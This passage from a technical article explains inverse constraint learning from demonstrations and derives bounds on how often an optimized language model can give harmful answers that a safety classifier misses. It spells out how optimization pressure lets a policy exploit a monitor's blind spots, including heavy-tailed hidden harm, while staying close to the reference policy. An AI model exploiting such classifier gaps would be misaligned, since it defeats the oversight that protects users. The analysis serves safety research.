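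It also acknowledges that yes-or-no labels don't show how harmful a run is. In the ten-run example, the share of runs labeled harmful is 10% whether the worst run has a cost of 12 or 60. A developer who wants the limit to reflect that difference needs someone to count the collisions in that run.

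## Inferring a constraint from how people behave

Some developers have neither labels nor comparisons, but have records of people doing the task safely. Suppose the quickest way across a warehouse runs along the forklift lane, and security footage shows workers walking around the lane instead. There is probably a rule against walking in it, even if nobody has written the rule down. *Inverse constraint learning* infers a constraint from the behaviour of people assumed to obey it.

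An older technique, *inverse reinforcement learning*, uses the same kind of data to infer a reward. It assumes the workers could have gone anywhere and looks for a reward that makes the long route their best choice. Inverse constraint learning starts from a known reward (here, for getting across quickly) and looks for a restriction that explains why the workers didn't earn more of it. The difference matters when the job changes. A robot that has learned only that the long route to the loading bay is rewarding has no reason to avoid the lane on its way to the canteen, whereas a ban on the lane applies to every trip. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to avoid accidents whatever its destination.

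### The likelihood of a ban

Suppose that 80% of workers would use the lane if there were no ban, and 20% would walk round it. Three workers cross the warehouse, and all three walk round the lane. The probability of this is 0.2³, or 0.8%, without a ban and 100% with a ban that everyone obeys, so the observations are 125 times more likely with a ban. The probability that there is a ban also depends on how common bans are. If only one route in a thousand had a ban, the three observations would raise the probability for this one to about 11%.

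Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this calculation to tasks with many possible routes. They borrow the *maximum-entropy* model from inverse reinforcement learning, in which people choose better routes more often but not always. If $R(\xi)$ is the reward of route $\xi$ and $C$ is a set of forbidden states and actions, then

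$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } \xi \text{ obeys } C,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\text{ obeys }C}e^{R(\xi')}.$$

In the warehouse, the lane has weight $e^R = 4$ and the long route has weight 1, so $Z$ is 5. Banning the lane removes its weight and lowers $Z$ to 1. Each walk along the long route is then five times as likely, and three such walks are 125 times as likely.

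The rewards of the observed routes don't depend on $C$, so the constraint with the highest likelihood is the one that minimizes $Z(C)$ without forbidding any observed route. This constraint forbids the routes that people would most probably have taken but didn't.

If applied without limit, this rule forbids everything that nobody did, even stepping on a floor tile that happened to go unused. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one small constraint at a time, such as a ban on a single state or action. Each time, they pick the constraint that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next one would barely improve the fit, measured by the KL divergence between the observed routes and the routes the model predicts. In a simulated grid, this method produced more false constraints with a looser stopping rule and fewer with more demonstrations.

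Another experiment tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked round an obstacle on the floor. The reward came from earlier recordings of people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three squares that weren't part of the obstacle. It left some of the obstacle's squares unmarked because the squares it had already marked made a visit to the others unlikely.

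### Optimizing, then forbidding

An algorithm can add up all the routes through a small grid, but not all the ways a robot arm can move. Most later methods therefore alternate between training a policy and updating the constraint. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe this as a game between two players:

1. The policy player maximizes reward under the current constraint.
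2. The constraint player looks for a constraint that penalizes the policies trained so far as much as possible, relative to the demonstrators.
3. The policy player trains again under the new constraint, and so on.

If $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected cost of policy $\pi$ under constraint $c$, and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrators' policy, the constraint player's choice after round $i$ is roughly

$$c_{i+1}=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\ \sum_{j\le i}\bigl[J_c(\pi_j)-J_c(\pi_E)\bigr],$$

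where $\mathcal F$ is the class of constraints under consideration. (The full formula also has a term that keeps successive choices from jumping about.) In the warehouse, the first policy would go straight down the forklift lane. The workers never do, so the constraint player forbids the lane. If the next policy cuts through the packing area, which the workers also avoid, the constraint player forbids that too.

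The budget is the learned cost that the demonstrators incurred, rather than a fixed number. Kim and colleagues prove that one of the constraints found over the rounds leads to a policy with at least the demonstrators' reward and a *true* cost at most slightly above theirs, with an excess that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

Kim and colleagues assume that the true constraint is in $\mathcal F$. The procedure makes the policy nearly as safe as the demonstrators under every constraint in $\mathcal F$, so the guarantee applies to true cost even though nobody has measured it. The guarantee is relative to the demonstrators, so if workers enter the lane on 2% of their crossings, the robot may do so too. The guarantee also covers only the task in the demonstrations.

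A constraint learned from a single task may be far too strict for a new task, because the constraint player is rewarded for forbidding every place the demonstrators didn't visit. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations of several tasks that share the same safety rules. For example, a person making toast and a person washing up move through different parts of a kitchen, but both avoid breaking plates.

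A wider range of demonstrators helps in the same way but doesn't remove the problem. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) generated 20 routes across a 6×6 grid. Half came from a simulated walker that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. Their algorithm sorted the unlabelled routes into two groups, estimated each group's preferences, and looked for constraints common to both. It correctly forbade the water, but it also forbade several harmless tiles that neither walker had visited.

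### Demonstrators who slip

Suppose ten workers cross the warehouse, and nine walk round while one uses the lane. Under a hard ban on using the lane, that one worker's route has zero probability, so the probability of all ten routes together is also zero, regardless of what the other nine do. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this weakness in their method, which can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it.

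The remedy is to allow for slips. If each worker has a 5% chance of using the lane despite a ban, the probability of nine long routes and one short one is $0.95^9\times0.05$, or about 3%. Without a ban it is $0.2^9\times0.8$, or about 0.00004%. The ban is now favoured by about 77,000 to 1. Other slip rates give similar conclusions:

| Assumed slip rate | Ratio in favour of a ban |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
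| 0.1% | 2,400 |
| 1% | 22,000 |
| 5% | 77,000 |
| 30% | 30,000 |

The exact slip rate hardly matters in this example, as long as it isn't zero, because the warehouse question has only two possible answers and the evidence strongly favors one of them. The estimated share of harmful answers was far more sensitive to the assumed flip rate.

The evidence would be much weaker if the workers had influenced one another. If eight of the nine had followed the first, there would be only two independent choices, one long and one short, and the ratio would favour no ban by about 3 to 1. Frequent violations can also make a real rule hard to detect. If four of the ten workers had independently used the lane, the calculation with a 5% slip rate would favour no ban by about 6 to 1, even though the lane would be just as dangerous.

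In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested how violations in the demonstrations affect four learning methods. They trained simulated robots with the true constraint and used them as demonstrators, then added random actions so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation. As that share rose, the learned policies broke the true constraint more often and earned less reward. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although its performance also fell sharply at 80%.

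Clean demonstrations didn't guarantee safe policies either. In a highway task built from recorded traffic, the car had to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The learned policies broke this rule in 19% to 41% of test runs, depending on the method. In a pendulum task that gave extra reward for moving towards the forbidden side, they broke the constraint in 39% to 100% of runs.

Noise causes a different problem for methods from control engineering, which work out the constraint from the mathematical conditions for an optimal movement. These methods require knowing exactly when the demonstrator is at the limit. A driver who keeps to a speed limit of 50 may drift between 48 and 51, and so appear to break the limit at some moments and stay below it at others. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger (2025), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation*, replace the strict limit with a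 penalty that allows for such errors. With noisy demonstrations in three simulated systems, this penalty gave better estimates than the traditional ways of relaxing the limit.

The surroundings can also cause a violation, for example when a gust of wind pushes a drone into forbidden airspace. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends Scobee and Sastry's method to such cases by using chance constraints, which allow a limited probability of entering a forbidden state. In the paper's grid example, with an allowed probability of 25%, the fifth constraint the method chose was correct, but the sixth was a mistake at the edge of the area covered by the demonstrations. The method also missed true constraints beyond that edge.

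Demonstrations that violate the constraint can help to infer it if someone can say which are worse. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses groups of demonstrations ranked by how badly they violate the constraint. A person only has to put the groups in order, not compare every pair of demonstrations. But this again requires human judgements of safety, which demonstrations were supposed to replace.

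### What demonstrations cannot reveal

A constraint affects behaviour only if it stops people from doing something they would otherwise have done. Suppose the warehouse also has a side door to a battery room, and only 2% of workers would use it without a rule. Seeing three workers not use the door makes a ban only 1.06 times more likely. It would take 239 such workers to provide as much evidence as the three who avoided the lane.

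In Scobee and Sastry's simulated grid, one of the true constraints forbade diagonal moves up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly anyone would have made such a move anyway, and the algorithm did not find the constraint. A robot that delivers batteries, however, would have a strong reason to use the side door.

The same problem would arise if the medical assistant learned its limits from pharmacists' past answers. Pharmacists don't tell customers to take ten times the normal dose of insulin, but they would gain nothing from saying so even if no rule forbade it. The absence of such answers is therefore weak evidence that they are forbidden. But the assistant's training may reward any answer that sounds confident, including answers that pharmacists had no reason to consider.

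A mistake about the reward can lead to the opposite error. Suppose the forklift lane is so cold and noisy that only 20% of workers would use it if there were no rule. Seeing three workers take the long route would then multiply the odds of a ban by only about 2. A developer who still believed the 80% figure would multiply them by 125, and would probably infer a rule that doesn't exist.

Many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that algorithms simplify the problem by assuming the reward is observable. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which infers limits on average cost instead of outright bans, lists this assumption as a limitation.

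One possible approach is to learn the reward from the demonstrations first and the constraint afterwards. Without constraints, and with the maximum-entropy model of behaviour, inverse reinforcement learning can recover the reward up to *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus when the agent leaves a state and subtracts a matching amount when it arrives in the next one. These changes cancel out over a run, so they don't affect which policy is best.

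Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this result generally fails when a constraint is *active*, meaning the demonstrators are at the limit. Their example has one decision with two options. The second option is worth 2 more than the first, but a rule allows people to choose it at most 75% of the time. Without the rule they would choose it 88% of the time, so with the rule they choose it exactly 75% of the time.

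An observer who doesn't know about the rule would conclude that the second option is worth 1.10 more, because that difference produces a 75% share when there is no limit. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because the limit would hold the share at 75% for any larger difference.

This ambiguity matters when the limit changes. If the limit rises to 90%, a difference of 1.10 predicts a share of 75%, the true difference of 2 predicts 88%, and a difference of 10 predicts 90%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a learned reward must match the true reward up to a constant, not just up to potential shaping, to carry over to every possible limit and to small changes in how the environment responds to actions.

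One way around the problem is to learn the reward from situations where the constraint doesn't apply. Scobee and Sastry did this in their experiment with volunteers, using recordings from before the obstacle was there. To do the same, a warehouse owner would need footage from before the forklifts arrived.

Even with a known reward, recovering the exact constraint takes a great deal of data. According to Kim and colleagues, exact recovery is possible if there are as many demonstrator policies as state-action pairs, the constraint prevents each policy from earning a higher reward, and no policy is a mixture of the others. Meeting this condition on a 6×6 grid with five actions per tile would take 180 policies. Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" in realistic problems and aim instead for a policy that is as safe as the demonstrators.

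### Failure and the point of no return

Even with ideal data, the learned constraint may not be the one the demonstrators had in mind. Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a shelf, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.5 metres from the shelf and can't steer away, it hasn't hit the shelf yet but can no longer avoid it.

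The *failure set* contains the states where failure has already happened, such as touching the shelf. The *backward reachable tube* contains these states and all the states from which failure is unavoidable. If the robot's brakes were four times as strong, it would need only half a metre to stop, so the tube would be smaller, but the failure set would be the same.

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that ideal inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. They begin with a lemma. Let $\mathcal F$ now stand for the failure set and $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$ for its tube. An expert who maximizes performance while never entering $\mathcal F$ has exactly the same best policies as an expert who never enters $\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)$. The proof has two parts:

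1. A policy that never enters the failure set can't enter the tube either, because from there it would be bound to fail.
2. A policy that never enters the tube can't enter the failure set, because the tube contains it.

The two experts therefore have the same permitted policies, so they also have the same best policies. Nobody can tell from watching a careful driver whether they are thinking "don't hit the tree" or "don't get into a position where I can't avoid the tree".

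The lemma explains why demonstrations can't distinguish the two sets. A further theorem shows that the learning procedure arrives at the tube. In the first round there is no constraint yet, and the policy behaves randomly enough to visit every state at least occasionally. The demonstrators visit every state outside the tube and none inside it. The constraint player then trains a classifier to separate the policy's states from the demonstrators'. The best possible classifier gives state $s$ the cost

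$$c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{demonstrators}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each visits the state. Inside the tube the denominator is zero, so the cost is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite.

The inference depends heavily on the assumption that the demonstrators visit every safe state. If they never visit a harmless corner of the warehouse, the denominator is zero there too, and the corner gets the same infinite cost as a state just before a crash. Qadri and colleagues note that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and that combining many tasks helps.

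The lemma also requires the limit to be exactly zero. If a budget allows a few seconds of contact with obstacles per shift, time in the tube can't replace time in the failure set. A robot that touches a shelf for one second may have spent three seconds in the tube, including the two seconds before contact when it could no longer stop. A budget set in seconds of contact would then be too strict if applied to the learned cost, which counts time in the tube.

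Qadri and colleagues tested the theory by simulating a car that had to drive round a circular obstacle. The car moved forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance such as wind could push it at up to 0.6 in each direction. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5, so it could reverse at up to 0.9. A sluggish version could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at no more than 0.1, too slowly to resist a strong push towards the obstacle. The agile version could also turn faster.

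Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starting points and goals, learned a constraint for each version of the car, and computed the true tubes with a separate numerical method. Both learned constraints looked similar to the true tubes, and the researchers attribute the errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations hardly covered. The sluggish car had the larger tube, while the agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle itself. Many earlier experiments also used agile systems, which may explain why researchers assumed that they were recovering the failure set.

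Because the tube depends on the vehicle, a constraint learned on one vehicle may not suit another. Qadri and colleagues work through three cases:

| Demonstrations from | Constraint used on | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A perfectly agile car | A less agile car | The best policy is about the same as with the car's own tube |
| A less agile car | A more agile car | The policy avoids states that the car could handle safely |
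| A moderately agile car | A sluggish car | The policy may also be too cautious |

In the first case, the learned constraint is just the obstacle, and a less agile car trained to avoid it over a whole run learns to brake early enough. In the third, the car has to avoid both the moderately agile car's tube and every state from which entering that tube is inevitable. A transferred constraint can make the task impossible. These conclusions come from the mathematics, and Qadri and colleagues did not test them in simulation.

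None of the three cases looks dangerous, but all of them assume that the new policy obeys the constraint from start to finish. Some robots use a simpler safeguard that brakes when the current state is forbidden. Suppose the robot with weak brakes used such a safeguard with the constraint learned from the robot with strong brakes. At 2 metres per second, the safeguard would start braking half a metre from the shelf, but this robot needs to start braking 2 metres away.

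Qadri and colleagues suggest a way to recover the failure set itself. Developers could collect demonstrations from vehicles that handle differently, learn a constraint from each, and keep only the states that all the constraints forbid. This would remove states from which a sluggish vehicle cannot avoid failure but an agile one can. The remaining states would be close to the failure set if at least one vehicle were agile enough.

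### Choosing a confidence level

With only a few demonstrations, there is a lot of uncertainty about the constraint. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method is meant to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

The method gives each run a feasibility value, interpreted as the share of people who would judge the run safe. A neural network produces a distribution over this share, and the method uses a value near the low end. Suppose the network's output for a run is equivalent to nine "safe" judgements and one "unsafe" one. The average is 0.83, but at 90% confidence the method uses 0.69, which the share exceeds with 90% probability. If the output were equivalent to 90 "safe" judgements and ten "unsafe" ones, the method would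 use 0.85, so more evidence in the same proportion loosens the constraint at the same confidence level.

Instead of human judgements, the method uses the network's comparison of each run with the demonstrations, which it assumes are safe. It also assumes that the reward is known and that the demonstrators earned as much of it as the true constraint allowed. The stated confidence accounts for having few demonstrations, but not for the possibility that these assumptions are wrong.

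Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots with a confidence level of 70%. During training, the share of runs that broke the true constraint fell below 30% for every robot except the pendulum. In a separate test on a walking robot, higher confidence levels led to fewer violations but also lower rewards, much as a stricter budget would. With the confidence level fixed at 80%, the reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 300. Developers can use this to judge whether they have enough data, and can collect more demonstrations if the policy is safe enough but its reward is too low.

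The violation rates are encouraging, but they don't directly test the confidence level, because an average over runs doesn't show how many of the learned constraints are too loose. Ten constraints could all be too loose and still lead to violations on only a fifth of the runs. A direct test would compare each learned constraint with the true one and count how often the learned one is at least as strict.

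### Learning without unsafe data

The alternating procedure trains its early policies before it has learned much about the constraint, so they tend to break it. This is harmless in a simulator but not in a warehouse. Some methods avoid this by learning from existing recordings, but they still need recordings of behaviour that may be unsafe.

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) introduced a method that learns the constraint from safe demonstrations only. The method first trains a model of how the robot moves. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, changes the actions slightly at random, and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If the altered version would have earned more reward, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

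In the warehouse, if cutting through the forklift lane is faster and an expert didn't do it, something must have prevented it. Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma that makes this reasoning precise. They assume that the expert's run is the best of all those that obey the constraint. If an altered stretch, followed by the best safe continuation, earns more than the expert did, then the altered stretch must break the constraint somewhere. Otherwise the whole run would be safe and better than the expert's.

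A short stretch can earn more reward now but lead to less reward later. For example, a robot might speed up for two seconds and then reach a dead end. The method therefore adds an estimate of future reward to each stretch's own reward before comparing stretches.

The training also uses the demonstrations. If an expert stops at a point although going further would increase the reward, the constraint is probably at its limit there. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem, express this mathematically. The method penalizes a learned constraint that violates these conditions.

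Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learned from 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and the true forbidden areas on a scale from 0 to 1. The new method averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced constraint violations by 35% to 97%. For a four-legged robot with a location limit, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps, and the reward rose slightly.

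The policies were still not fully safe. In the maze with a disk-shaped obstacle, a robot that planned its path with the learned constraint spent 8% of its time inside the obstacle, compared with none when it planned with the true constraint.

The lemma requires demonstrators to act optimally within the constraint as well as obey it. If a worker takes an unnecessary detour out of habit, every shorter path looks forbidden, including the safe ones. Zhang and colleagues don't expect their demonstrators to be perfectly optimal, and treat the comparison of rewards as a practical guide. They also assume that the reward is known and that the learned model of movement stays accurate away from the demonstrations.

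A simpler experiment suggests that the method is less accurate when the demonstrations look less than optimal. The form of the constraint was known, and the method had to estimate a single number, the furthest point that a robot may reach in one direction. For a running robot, the true value was −3 and the method's estimate was −2.98. For the four-legged robot, whose demonstrations fitted the optimality conditions less well, the true value was also −3 but the estimate was −2.05. That limit is too strict, so it lowers reward but causes no violations. ICSDICE's estimate for the same robot was −3.99, which would let it go almost one unit past the true limit.

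Demonstrators can also be wrong about what is safe. If every worker steps over a frayed cable because it saves time, the demonstrations contain no evidence that the cable is dangerous. The methods that treat every demonstration as safe would learn to permit stepping over it, and more footage of the same workers would make the mistake look better supported.

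## From accuracy on labelled data to a bound on the optimized policy

The medical classifier missed only 20 harmful answers in 10,000, but all 10,000 came from the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, makes the general point that accurate predictions on one policy's answers don't guarantee good behaviour by the policy that training produces.

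*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference policy gives two of them a probability of 49% each and the third a probability of 2%. The third answer is poor but has the highest reward. Reward and quality correlate positively because the poor answer is rare, but optimization makes it more common.

A developer can bound how often the optimized policy gives unsafe answers that the classifier misses if they know how often the reference policy gives such answers and how far training has moved the policy from the reference.

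### The largest density ratio

The classifier either flags a harmful answer or misses it, so the share of harmful answers is at most the flagged share plus the missed share. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of missed violations under the reference policy, which is 0.2% in the medical example. The *density ratio* of an answer is how many times more likely it is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy, and $M$ is the largest such ratio. If $B$ is the set of missed violations, then

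$$\sum_{y\in B}\pi(y)=\sum_{y\in B}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le M\sum_{y\in B}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)=M\varepsilon,$$

and therefore

$$\text{harmful share}\le\text{flagged share}+M\varepsilon.$$

If $M$ is 20 and the classifier flags 0.5% of the optimized assistant's answers, up to 4% of the answers can be missed violations and up to 4.5% can be harmful. A policy can actually reach this limit:

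| Out of 10,000 answers | Reference policy | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 180 | 50 |
| Harmful, missed | 20 | 400 |
| Harmless, flagged | 98 | 0 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 9,702 | 9,550 |

The share of answers flagged has fallen from 2.78% to half the budget, while the share that are harmful has more than doubled. The classifier caught 90% of the reference policy's harmful answers but catches only 11% of the optimized policy's.

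A ratio of 20 is small for a language model, because it writes an answer word by word and small changes in each word's probability multiply. If training makes each word of a 100-word answer 3% more likely, the whole answer becomes 19 times as likely. At 7% per word, it becomes 868 times as likely. Once $M$ reaches 500, the bound on missed violations is 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### The KL divergence

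Developers usually penalize the KL divergence instead of limiting the largest ratio. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the optimized policy's answers. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It also limits the share $p$ of missed violations under the optimized policy:

1. Sort all answers into two groups, missed violations and everything else. Merging answers into groups can't increase the KL divergence, so
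$$p\log\frac{p}{\varepsilon}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\le \mathrm{KL}.$$
2. The left side is at least $p\log(1/\varepsilon)-\log 2$, because $p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is never below $-\log 2$ and the remaining term is never negative.
3. Rearranging gives
$$p\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2% and a KL divergence of 3 nats, this bound allows up to 59% of answers to be missed violations. A sharper proof would hardly lower this limit, because solving the inequality in step 1 exactly gives 59.1%, and some policy reaches that figure.

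The short formula is too pessimistic when the policy has barely changed. At a KL divergence of zero, it allows 11% missed violations, even though the policy is the same as before. The exact inequality is tighter there, but it still allows about 4.6% at 0.1 nats. To guarantee that missed violations stay below 0.5%, the developer would have to keep the KL divergence below 0.0016 nats, which leaves almost no room for training.

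An average distance is a poor measure of changes in rare events because a rare event contributes little to the average. In the table above, each missed violation became 20 times as likely, which is a log ratio of $\log 20$, or about 3 nats. Only 4% of the optimized policy's answers are missed violations, so together they add 0.12 nats to the average. The other answers became slightly less likely on average, which subtracts 0.02 nats. The optimized policy is therefore only about 0.1 nats from the reference policy, even though it more than doubled the harm.

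*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the *coverage profile*, the share of answers whose density ratio is at least $N$. The paper uses it to assess whether a language model gives enough probability to the good answers in its training data, but its inequality holds for any two distributions. For $N\ge e$, the share is at most $\mathrm{KL}/\log(N/e)$, and in the worst case it can be that large. At a KL divergence of 3 nats, up to 51% of the optimized policy's answers could be at least 1,000 times as likely as before optimization. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph puzzle, the KL divergence improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse.

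The coverage profile also leads to a more practical bound. Missed violations with a density ratio below $N$ make up at most $N\varepsilon$ of the optimized policy's answers, and the rest can't exceed the share of answers with a ratio of $N$ or more:

$$p\le N\varepsilon+\text{share of answers with a ratio of at least }N.$$

A developer who can compute both policies' probabilities can estimate that last share from a sample. If 0.3% of the answers have a ratio of 10 or more, at most 2.3% can be missed violations, however large those ratios are. But a harmless change of style also raises the ratio. If training teaches the assistant to begin every answer with a greeting that the reference policy rarely used, nearly all its answers will have high ratios, and the bound will be useless even if the advice is the same.

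### Choosing the best of 16 answers

A developer can also improve an assistant without further training by generating several answers with the reference policy and returning the one with the highest helpfulness score. With 16 answers, the returned answer can be a missed violation only if at least one of the 16 is a missed violation. The probability of that is at most 16 × 0.2%, or 3.2%, regardless of how the answers are scored.

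The density-ratio bound gives the same figure. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact distribution of the chosen answer, which implies that no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely. The paper also proves that the KL divergence is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. With only two equally likely answers, for example, the KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. For $n=16$ the formula gives 1.84 nats, and the KL bound then allows about 41% missed violations.

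The *average* density ratio over the optimized policy's answers lies between these two measures. If this average is $C$, the missed share is at most $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that implies $C$ is at most $n^2/(2n-1)$, or 8.3 for $n = 16$ answers.

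| Measure of change | Upper limit for best of 16 | Missed violations it allows |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 41% |
| Average density ratio | 8.3 | 13% |
| Largest density ratio | 16 | 3.2% |

The true worst case is 3.15%, which occurs when missed violations always have the highest helpfulness scores. All three bounds are correct, but only the last is close to 3.15%.

No method of choosing answers can avoid some dependence on coverage in general. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's mean squared error, $\varepsilon^2$, on the reference policy's answers. They show that for every method, there is a case where it falls short of a better policy, whose average density ratio is at most $C$, by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. They also note that the largest ratio can be exponentially large when the average ratio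 is small, so the tightest bound in the table is often unavailable for trained policies.

### What the reference policy has to cover

If the optimized assistant can give an answer that the reference policy would never give, the density ratio is infinite and so is $M$. The labelled data contain no information about such answers. The same problem arises with new kinds of question, such as parents asking about children's doses when the developer measured $\varepsilon$ only on questions about adults.

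The reference policy may also only imitate the people the developer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that a policy can have a small KL divergence from the imitation but an infinite one from the people. Suppose pharmacists never recommend a certain overdose, but a model trained on their answers does so once in 1,000 answers. An optimized policy identical to the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model and an infinite one from the pharmacists.

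Cohen and colleagues argue that this gets worse in unfamiliar situations. When a careful imitator doesn't know what the pharmacists would do, there are many actions it can't rule out, so it gives each of them some probability. Training can then make those actions more likely with little increase in KL divergence. They prove this for an idealized Bayesian imitator, and show that the KL limit needed to prevent it loosens extremely slowly as the training data grow. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the ideal version is impossible to compute, so they could not test it.

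### Measuring the missed violations

The bounds also require an estimate of $\varepsilon$, and they multiply any error in that estimate by $M$. If raters correctly judge 10,000 answers and find 20 missed violations, the 95% confidence interval for $\varepsilon$ is about 0.12% to 0.31%. At $M=20$, the limit on missed violations could be from 2.4% to 6.2%. If the raters found none, $\varepsilon$ could still be as high as 0.03%, which would make the limit 0.6%.

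Wrong labels in the test set can do more damage. With a flip rate of 5%, 485 of the 9,702 harmless answers that the classifier didn't flag would be labelled "harmful", as would 19 of the 20 missed violations. The developer would measure an $\varepsilon$ of 5.04% instead of 0.2%, and the bound at $M=20$ would exceed 100%.

Correcting for the flip rate is as sensitive to small errors here as it was for the overall harmful rate. Assuming a flip rate of 4.9% instead of 5% raises the limit on missed violations from 4% to 6.1%. Having experts recheck the 504 unflagged answers labelled harmful would be better, because they would find the 19 real violations among them.

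The opposite error is harder to find and makes the bound too low. Suppose raters wrongly approve 15 of the 20 missed violations and make no other mistakes. The measured $\varepsilon$ is then 0.05%, and the bound on the share of harmful answers is 1.5%, although the true share could be 4.5%. This is a realistic danger because the classifier was trained on human labels, so it tends to miss what raters miss. To find the mistake, experts would have to recheck answers that both the classifier and the raters approved, of which there are more than 9,700.

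### Costs without an upper limit

So far the true cost of an answer has been 0 or 1. If it measured severity instead, such as the number of people harmed, it might have no upper limit, and the average harm could then be arbitrarily large even if the KL divergence were small.

This follows from a result about rewards by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the learned reward as the sum of true utility and an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$ as $x$ grows. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. When the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, these policies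 are practically no more useful than the reference policy.

The proof makes extreme values slightly more common. To apply it to safety, let $X$ be the harm that the learned cost leaves out, and suppose that $X$ exceeds any level $x\ge1$ with probability $1/x^2$ under the reference policy. Its average is 2. Each row of the next table describes a policy that raises the average to about 12:

| Harm level $x$ | Probability of exceeding it, reference policy | Probability, new policy | KL divergence (nats) |
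|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 | 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 0.0006 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | 1 in 2 million | 0.000008 |

The average harm is the same in each row, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the learned cost has an upper limit, such rare answers hardly affect its average, so the policy could also stay within the cost budget.

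The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will produce them. In the setting that Kwa and colleagues study, the error is part of the reward, so training pushes toward such policies. When the error is in the safety constraint instead, training pushes toward answers with hidden harm only if those answers also earn more reward.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to a yes/no classifier. With a classifier, the hidden harm of an answer is 1 for a missed violation and at most 0 otherwise, so its average can't exceed 1. As the KL divergence goes to zero, the share of missed violations goes back to $\varepsilon$. For the medical assistant, the 0.2% rate of missed violations is high enough that a moderate KL divergence allows a lot of harm even without a heavy tail.

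If errors are light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence limits how far the average error can rise. If the error is also independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises utility without limit. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that errors and utility don't seem to be independent in practice.

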